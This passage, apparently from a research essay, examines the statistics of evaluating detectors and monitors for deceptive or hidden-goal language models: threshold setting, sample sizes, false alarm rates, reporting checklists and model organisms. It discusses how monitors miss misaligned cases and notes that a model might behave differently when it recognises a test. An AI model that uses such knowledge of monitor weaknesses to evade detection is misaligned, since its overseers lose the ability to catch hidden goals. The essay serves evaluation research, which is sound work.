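The corrected threshold caught fewer lies, so it must have been higher, and the original one must have allowed too many false alarms. This is slightly surprising, because single tokens vary more than averages do, which should have made the original threshold too high. Differences in answer length are one possible explanation. Suppose 980 of 1,000 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other 20 have five tokens each and high scores. The short answers are 2% of the answers but only 0.05%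 of the tokens, so they hardly affect a percentile taken over tokens. The threshold could then be lower than all 20 of the high scores, for a false positive rate of 2%.

The share of missed lies rose from 4% to 27%, but the AUC did not change, because the correction moved only the threshold. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper had already warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

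### Setting a threshold from few controls

Even with correct code, a threshold based on few controls is imprecise. If a team sets it at the highest of *n* control scores, a new control will exceed it with an average probability of 1/(*n* + 1). More generally, a threshold at the *k*-th highest score has an average false positive rate of *k*/(*n* + 1), as Berlin (2026) explains in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. With six controls, the lowest average rate the team can get this way is 1/7, or 14%.

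The actual rate varies around this average, with variance α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2) for a target rate α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives this result for a closely related problem. The table applies it to a target of 1%. The last column is for a detector with an AUC of 0.9 and normally distributed scores with equal spread, which would catch 30% of organisms at a false alarm rate of exactly 1%.

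| Controls used to set the threshold | True false positive rate, 95% range | Resulting detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% | 5% to 51% |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 22% to 38% |
| 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 28% to 33% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) advises using about 1,000 cases for most purposes, but its example has a target error rate of 10%. With 1,000 cases, the true rate is usually within two percentage points of that target. If the target is 1%, the true rate can easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

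With only six controls, a team can reach 1% only by assuming a shape for the distribution. In the twelve-model example, the controls have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.066. If their scores are normally distributed, there are at least three ways to set a "1%" threshold:

| Method | Threshold | Organisms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact | 0.60 | 6 of 6 |
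| Allow for estimation error, so that the false positive rate averages 1% over repeated studies | 0.69 | 3 of 6 |
| Require 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 1% | 0.79 | 1 of 6 |

The AUC is 1 in all three cases.

Choosing the threshold on the test data adds another error. When the groups overlap, the threshold that performs best does so partly by chance. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that cutoffs chosen on a study's own participants overstated the detection rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* notes that exact intervals are accurate only if the threshold comes from a separate data set.

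That separate data set also has to resemble the cases the detector will be used on. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents with a threshold that gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new harmless replies with different task templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Sampling error cannot explain this, because zero alarms in 192 independent cases rule out a rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence. Gao's thresholds, set for a 10% false alarm rate, likewise produced rates of 19% to 20% on the agent test.

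### How many cases a claim needs

Solving the exact binomial bound for the sample size gives the number of cases needed to show that an error rate is below *p* with 95% confidence, provided that no errors occur:

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. The formula applies equally to false alarms among controls and misses among organisms.

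| Error rate | Cases needed to show a lower rate, if there are no errors | If there is one error | Cases needed to estimate this rate to within ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 320 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 16,000 |

The second column is a minimum, because even a good detector may make an error. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 299 cases. A team that wants to be fairly sure of demonstrating a rate below 1% should plan for more than 299 cases.

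Gao's test of web agents had only 23 independent negative cases, fewer than the 29 needed to set a threshold for 10% false alarms. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and produced no false alarms, which Gao declined to present as a success.

The last column uses Berlin's rule that estimating a rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value takes about 4/(*r*²*p*) cases. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that such large numbers are needed because even 10,000 negatives produce only ten false alarms at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably.

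Detection rates are usually much higher than 1%, so fewer cases give a useful estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 labelled positives are enough to estimate a detection rate of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. It adds that finding 100 may be the main difficulty if violations are rare.

For the AUC, a team can use the formula from Hanley and McNeil with their shortcut for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Its failure at an observed AUC of 1 does not matter here, because the team inserts the AUC it expects. For a true AUC of 0.9, the formula gives:

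| Models in each group | 6 | 12 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the AUC | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With six organisms and 60 controls, the standard error is still 0.09.

Comparing two detectors takes larger samples than evaluating one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each detector needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. This assumes that each detector is tested on a separate sample. Testing both on the same models usually requires fewer models.

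### What to count for each claim

All these numbers refer to independent cases, which can be transcripts, models or families.

| Claim | What to count | Minimum, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor raises false alarms on under 1% of one model's transcripts | Independent transcripts from that model | 299 harmless transcripts |
| A detector that gives one verdict per model wrongly flags under 1% of clean models | Clean models | 299 controls |
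| A detector misses under 5% of new organisms from a known recipe | Training runs with that recipe | 59 organisms |
| A detector misses under 5% of new kinds of organism | Organism families | 59 families, with one organism each |

The first claim is easy to test, since a team can generate 299 transcripts quickly. Testing the second is practical only for small models. The detector flagged seven of Bulut's 320 clean versions of a tiny model, and even with that many versions, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is 0.9% to 4.5%.

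A claim about transcripts from new models falls in between. In the twelve-model example, a threshold of 0.74 on single transcripts gives an average false positive rate of 1% across the six controls, but the rate ranges from 0.03% for the lowest-scoring control to 3.5% for the highest. A seventh control with a mean score of 0.60 would have a rate of 10%.

The detection rate is equally uneven. At this threshold, the probe flags 74% of transcripts from organism 1 and 12% of those from organism 6, and the overall average is 40%. The same probe has an AUC of 0.92 over transcripts and 1 over models.

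The design effect gives a rough estimate of how many independent transcripts a sample is equivalent to. If the team collects 500 transcripts from each of the six controls, and false alarms within a model have a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 116 independent ones. That is too few to show that the false alarm rate on new models is below 1%, even if the detector raises no false alarms in the sample.

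### Should small studies report detection at low false positive rates?

Privacy researchers have faced a similar choice of metric. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) studies attacks that try to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. It recommends reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or 0.001%, along with an ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make results at low false positive rates visible. One well-known attack detected no training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

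The same argument applies to safety monitors, because the best method can depend on the false positive rate. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guard model, which judges whether another model is misbehaving, with two statistical checks for unusual data. These are the shares of misaligned cases that each combination caught:

| Method | At 0.5% false positives | At 1% | At 2% |
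|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity check | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis check | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both checks | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

A different combination comes first in each column, although some of the differences are small and may be due to chance.

Small studies cannot estimate the detection rate at a false positive rate as low as 1%. With six controls, the observed false positive rate can be 0% or 17%, but nothing in between. Software asked for the detection rate at 1% will typically report the share of organisms that score above the highest control. In the example this share is 100%, but the threshold's true false positive rate averages 14%, so the "1%" label is wrong.

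Many medical studies are also too small to establish high detection rates, even without a strict limit on false alarms. *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening tool* examined 103 studies. In 84 of them, the lower limit of the 95% interval for the detection rate was below 80%, and only two had a lower limit of at least 90%.

The objection to reporting detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate holds for verdicts on whole models but is much weaker for monitors that read transcripts. A team with twelve models can easily collect the 1,600 harmless transcripts per model needed to estimate a 1% false alarm rate reasonably well. It can then report each organism's detection rate at that false alarm rate, as a result about these models only. For verdicts on whole models, the team has no valid estimate at 1% and should not report one filled in by software.

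### Adapters and public suites

A team can produce more models with less compute by training LoRA adapters instead of full models. It might train 300 benign adapters on one base model. These count as 300 models for a claim about further adapters made in the same way, but as a single cluster for a claim about other base models. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is at most ten, however many adapters the team trains. The drop in Lelle's results from a small base model to a larger one suggests that this limit matters in practice.

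Published organisms save even more work, but many are closely related. Cooney and colleagues list seven families of open-weight suites with at least 80 organisms in total. AuditBench accounts for 56 of these, and about 65 of the 80 share a base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Any quirk of that base model can affect most of the collection. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A detector that relies on a model's answers about itself could therefore have a much higher false positive rate on controls built from Llama 3.3 70B than on controls built from Qwen. Adding more organisms from the same suites would not reveal this difference.

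Public suites also lose some value as tests when many teams use them. If developers adjust their detectors until they work on AuditBench, a good score there partly reflects that tuning. TrojAI reduced this problem by keeping separate models for a final check. Results from different papers that used the same organisms are also not independent, because an unusually easy organism raises the scores in all of them.

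Suites often lack suitable controls, as AuditBench does, and adapters are most useful for making them. Benign controls are easier to make than organisms because nobody has to verify a hidden belief. A team can train them on matched harmless data, starting from the same base models as the published organisms. If the organisms are full fine-tunes, the controls should be too, because otherwise a detector could separate the groups by recognising adapters.

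## How to report a detection result from few models

Few teams will have the 299 controls or 59 organism families that the most ambitious claims need, so most detector papers will keep reporting results from a few models. Such a paper can still be useful if readers can see how small the study was and what its numbers refer to. Medical journals have used reporting checklists to try to ensure this for studies of diagnostic tests.

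### What medical checklists ask for

The main checklist is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), first published in 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. Authors should report what the test is for, how they recruited participants, how they established who had the disease, whether they chose the cut-off in advance, and how precise their estimates are. The 2015 version also includes items for the study's hypothesis, because results are easier to interpret generously without one, and for an explanation of the sample size. Authors should also give a registration number, because registering a study before it starts makes selective reporting harder.

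*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or modified 18 items for tests that use AI, after consultation with more than 240 people. The form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, covers the sample sizes used in training, validation and testing. It also covers how an external test set differs from the training data, and whether the data have the mix of cases that users would meet in practice. One research team published its completed form with the sample size line blank.

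*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a third checklist, with 27 items for reporting studies of prediction models. These models combine several measurements into an estimate of risk, much as a probe combines activations. Under the checklist, authors should describe any tuning, explain how they chose thresholds, and report how performance varies between clusters such as hospitals. They should also give the numbers of participants and positive cases separately for development, tuning and evaluation. A shorter list for abstracts includes the number of participants and a confidence interval for performance.

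A paper can satisfy a checklist and still be wrong. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. Under STARD, papers should report estimates with their precision, and an interval from 1.00 to 1.00 would technically comply.

### Whether checklists improved reporting

Reporting improved only slightly after the 2003 version of STARD came out. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations showing that studies reported an average of 1.4 more items (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2).

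Requiring the checklist may help more than recommending it. The journal *Radiology* made STARD mandatory in 2016, and *Has the quality of reporting improved* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 of the journal's studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of checklist items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. The share of papers with a diagram of how participants moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%, but the share that explained their sample size rose only from 5% to 11%. Authors can draw a diagram after the study ends, but they have to plan a sample size beforehand. This difference doesn't explain why only 11% included a table of test results against true diagnoses, which takes minutes to make. The comparison covers one journal and has no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

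Reporting did not clearly improve after TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI. In *TRIPOD statement*, Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020) examined 70 papers in seven leading medical journals and found that 74% of items were reported before the checklist and 76% after it. Papers that cited TRIPOD were no more complete than those that didn't. Some methods did improve. For example, the share of studies that checked whether predicted risks matched observed rates rose from 66% to 87%, though the checklist may not have been the cause.

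Reporting remains incomplete in more recent work. According to *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, machine-learning studies reported 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, while conventional studies reported 38% of the older TRIPOD items. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes a check of joint-replacement abstracts in which fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval. Many authors may not use the reporting checklists. Only five of the 74 ultrasound studies in *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* mentioned following STARD in their methods.

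A checklist for detector papers would therefore probably do little unless conferences and journals enforced it. It should also be short, since *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use.

### Which items suit detector papers

*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* separates STARD's general items, which suit any study of patients, from those specific to test accuracy. Most of the specific ones have an equivalent for detectors, and so do a few of the others:

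| Medical item | Equivalent for a detector |
|---|---|
| Intended role of the test, such as triage, add-on or replacement | Whether an alarm starts a further audit or settles the matter |
| Flow of participants | How many models the team trained, dropped and tested, with reasons |
| Reference standard, the best available way to establish the diagnosis | How the team checked that each organism has the behaviour or belief |
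| Severity of disease | How often each organism shows the behaviour |
| Other diagnoses among people without the disease | Ordinary faults of the controls, such as flattering users |
| Whether people reading the test knew the diagnosis | Whether people interpreting the detector's output knew which models were organisms |
| Variation between hospitals | Variation between organism families and base models |

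Szablewski and colleagues excluded one distilled student because its output was incoherent. They also left the submarine organisms trained on documents out of their main results, because an investigator could often guess the behaviour of the OLMo versions from ordinary output. Reporting these exclusions matters because a reader who saw only the final set of organisms could not judge whether leaving the others out had affected the results.

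Checklist items about consent, adverse events and patients' demographics do not apply. Two other items have no good answer. One, in STARD, is whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series, but model organisms do not exist until researchers build them. The other, in STARD-AI, is whether the data match the expected mix of cases, but nobody knows how common hidden goals are in deployed models. Collins and colleagues advise authors to say when information is unknown or irrelevant, and researchers reporting detector results could do the same.

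The medical checklists STARD and TRIPOD+AI have no item for the total number of versions the authors tried, and no guidance on what to report when the usual interval has zero width.

### A reporting list

The following eight items would cover most of what a reader needs. None of them requires the team to train another model.

1. Give the number of models, organism families and base models, in the abstract as well as the methods. "2,400 transcripts" and "twelve models from one base model" can describe the same data, but only the latter tells readers how far the result might generalise.

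2. Plot every model's score, with one dot per model. With perfect separation, the ROC curve always follows the left and top edges of the plot, so it contains no information about the scores. Twelve dots show that the gap between the groups is only 0.07, while the organisms' scores spread over 0.20. They also let readers calculate whatever interval they prefer.

3. Name the unit that the analysis resampled or treated as independent. "Bootstrap 95% CI" could refer to transcripts, prompts, models or families. In the example, switching from transcripts to models made the interval for the transcript-level AUC about six times as wide.

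4. If the AUC is 1, the usual interval has zero width, so give a one-sided lower bound and its assumptions instead. A sentence should explain why the two-sided interval is missing, as Kolev and colleagues did for their sepsis test.

5. Count the configurations tried, including layers, token positions, prompts and score directions, and say which data the team used to choose between them. Readers can then correct for the search. If the probe in the example were the best of ten on the test models, a Bonferroni correction would raise its *p*-value from 0.001 to 0.011 and lower the assumption-free bound from 0.61 to 0.41.

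6. Describe how the team built the controls, including their base model, the topic and amount of training data, and the type of fine-tuning. Without this, a reader cannot tell whether the detector responds to hidden behaviour or to fine-tuning.

7. Report results by family, even if each has only one or two models. A pooled figure need not resemble any of its parts. The sepsis patients came from two sub-studies, in which Kolev and colleagues found AUCs of 0.737 and 0.882, yet the pooled AUC was 0.730, lower than both.

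8. Give the operating threshold, when the team chose it, and the calibration data behind it, including whether one case was a token, an answer or a model. The deception probe whose detection rate fell from 96% to 73% shows how much this detail can matter. A brief statement is enough. Cooney and colleagues, for example, say that they chose their judge's cut-off of 8 by rule of thumb and did not tune it on validation data.

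Medical researchers often report how well a model ranks patients by risk but not how well it is calibrated. Of the 75 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of AI for sepsis, 64 gave an AUC or its equivalent, but only 38 reported how well predicted risks matched observed ones.

### The same result in two abstracts

McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, stress the importance of abstracts because they influence researchers' decisions. Here is how a team might conventionally summarise the twelve-model study:

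> We introduce an activation probe that detects hidden behaviours in language models. It achieves perfect detection (AUROC 1.00, 95% CI 1.00–1.00) on 2,400 transcripts from aligned and misaligned models. This shows that activation probes can reliably reveal when a model is hiding its goals.

Suppose the team had trained the probe on prompted lies and fixed all its settings in advance. The data would then support this version:

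> We tested whether an activation probe gives higher scores to models with a hidden behaviour. We fine-tuned six copies of one base model to have the behaviour (organisms) and six on harmless data (controls). Before scoring these models, we trained the probe on prompted lies and fixed its layer, token position and score direction. We averaged the scores of 200 transcripts per model and analysed the twelve averages. All six organisms (0.61 to 0.81) scored above all six controls (0.36 to 0.54), for an AUROC of 1.00. Assuming independent training runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the AUROC for further models made in the same way is 0.61. An exact permutation test gave *p* = 0.001. We tested one behaviour, one training recipe and one base model, and did not check whether the probe responds to the topic of the training data. Six controls are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm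 rate.

The conventional abstract gives the wrong sample size for its AUC. The 1.00 comes from twelve averages, while the AUC over the 2,400 transcripts is 0.92. The revised abstract states the number of models and explains the averaging, so a reader can see what the team compared.

The bound of 0.61 replaces the zero-width interval and applies only to further models made in the same way. On its own, it might make the result look weaker than it is, so the abstract also gives the *p*-value, which shows that luck is an unlikely explanation. Both numbers depend on the team having fixed the probe beforehand, so the abstract should include that fact. The two ranges show how close the groups came to overlapping.

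The revised version replaces "detects hidden behaviours" with a narrower statement about scores because the team installed only one behaviour. It also replaces "aligned and misaligned models" with a description of the two kinds of training. It omits the claim about concealed goals because the team never established what the models believed or wanted. The last two sentences address the most likely misreadings, that the probe would work on other models and that it is ready to use as an alarm.

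The revised abstract is about three times as long. A team with room for only one sentence could write: "The probe ranked all six organisms above all six controls from one base model (one-sided 95% lower bound on AUROC 0.61)."

Kolev and colleagues' abstract is a good example. It reports the perfect AUC, then the less flattering results for random gene panels and other intensive-care patients, and ends by attributing the near-perfect score to an easy benchmark.

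### Weak and strong hopes for a detector

How much evidence a paper needs depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several auditing tools. It may respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, and a moderate signal is enough because auditors combine it with other evidence. Under the strong hope, a detector lets auditors make confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

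Cooney and colleagues give reasons to pursue each. The weak hope is about preventing harm, whatever the model believes, and a model could have a bad goal without knowing it well enough to report it. But the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goal to follow a coherent plan across many conversations. Evidence of that awareness could then be more informative than a single harmful action, which might be a mistake unlikely to recur.

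For the weak hope, it may be enough to show that the organisms misbehave and that the detector helps catch them. Bossuyt and colleagues note that how much a test adds to other tests can be more informative than its accuracy alone. If a judge reading the transcripts already catches five of the six organisms, a probe that catches all six adds only one. A paper that presents a probe as an auditing tool should therefore list which organisms the other tools missed. With good controls, the twelve-model result would justify trying the probe in an audit.

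The strong hope needs organisms with verified beliefs and a much lower miss rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability π that a model believes it has a bad goal, and the detector raises no alarm. The remaining probability is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{\pi(1-\mathrm{TPR})+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR})},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Catching six organisms out of six is compatible with a detection rate of 61%. After heavy tuning, the best single-layer detector that Cooney and colleagues tried on GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which they consider too low for the strong hope. The table shows the probability that remains in each case:

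| Probability before the test | Detection rate 61%, no false alarms | Detection rate 91%, false alarms 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 9% |

If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has the problem a detector looks for, a negative result can lower that probability below 5% only if the detector misses fewer than about 5.3% of models with the problem. This is true even if the detector never raises a false alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is that low requires testing 56 model organisms and detecting the problem in all of them. If the claim covers new kinds of organism, it requires 56 families without a miss.

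Larger samples would not solve every problem with the strong claim. Cooney and colleagues sketch the full argument and identify gaps in it. They point out that beliefs are difficult to verify, and that a capable model might recognise the test and lie more detectably there than in real use. Researchers also have fewer resources than frontier developers, so the organisms they build may be easier to catch than a model that acquired its goals in frontier training. Cooney and colleagues did not train their organisms to evade detectors. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach for current methods, while the weak hope remains plausible.

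### Objections

A study of model organisms that only aims to show that a method can work can reasonably rely on one clear success, and it does not need a lower bound on the AUC. It still has to rule out luck and irrelevant differences between the groups, so readers need to know how many configurations the team tried and how it built the controls. The paper should also not headline the AUC, because readers will take 1.00 as a measure of how well the method works. Success with one recipe may not carry over to the next, because results varied widely across the recipes that Szablewski and colleagues tried.

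STARD allows exploratory analyses as long as authors distinguish them from planned ones. Wide intervals may still discourage this work, because reviewers may prefer a rival paper that reports an interval from 1.00 to 1.00 over one with a lower bound of 0.61. But a team that reports the wide interval is less likely to be contradicted later. If another group repeats the study and finds an AUC of 0.80, that result is compatible with a lower bound of 0.61 but not with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. Bowyer and colleagues also show that exact and Wilson intervals for a proportion take only a few lines of Python to calculate.

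Teams that cannot afford to train more models can use published organisms. Szablewski and colleagues have released their 61 trained organisms and most of their distilled students, along with the training data. These are small models with harmless behaviours, so they suit tests of tools that identify trained behaviours better than tests of lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues have released their 13 organisms, which do lie, but those are built on two closely related base models. For very large models, the cost may still be too high. A team that can afford only six organisms should make a narrower claim that six organisms can support.

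The hardest objection to answer is that formal intervals lend false rigour to a non-random sample. The team chose the base model, the behaviour and the recipe, so a bound of 0.61 can look more scientific than it is. Medicine has a similar problem, since many diagnostic studies use whichever patients are available. Under STARD, authors should describe how they chose participants and still report the precision of their estimates.

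Runs of a single recipe differ randomly in their seeds and the order of their training data, so it is reasonable to treat new runs as further draws from the same process. The team can also assign its twelve seeds to the two kinds of training at random. The permutation test's *p*-value then follows from this random assignment and needs no assumption about a wider population. The test addresses only whether the choice of training data affected the probe's scores in these twelve runs.

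Organism families and base models are not chosen at random, so a claim about new ones depends on a judgement that they resemble those already tested. The team should state and defend that judgement. The lower bound still limits what the team can claim. Even if the twelve models had been a random sample, the data would be compatible with an AUC as low as 0.61, and choosing the models for convenience cannot justify a higher figure.
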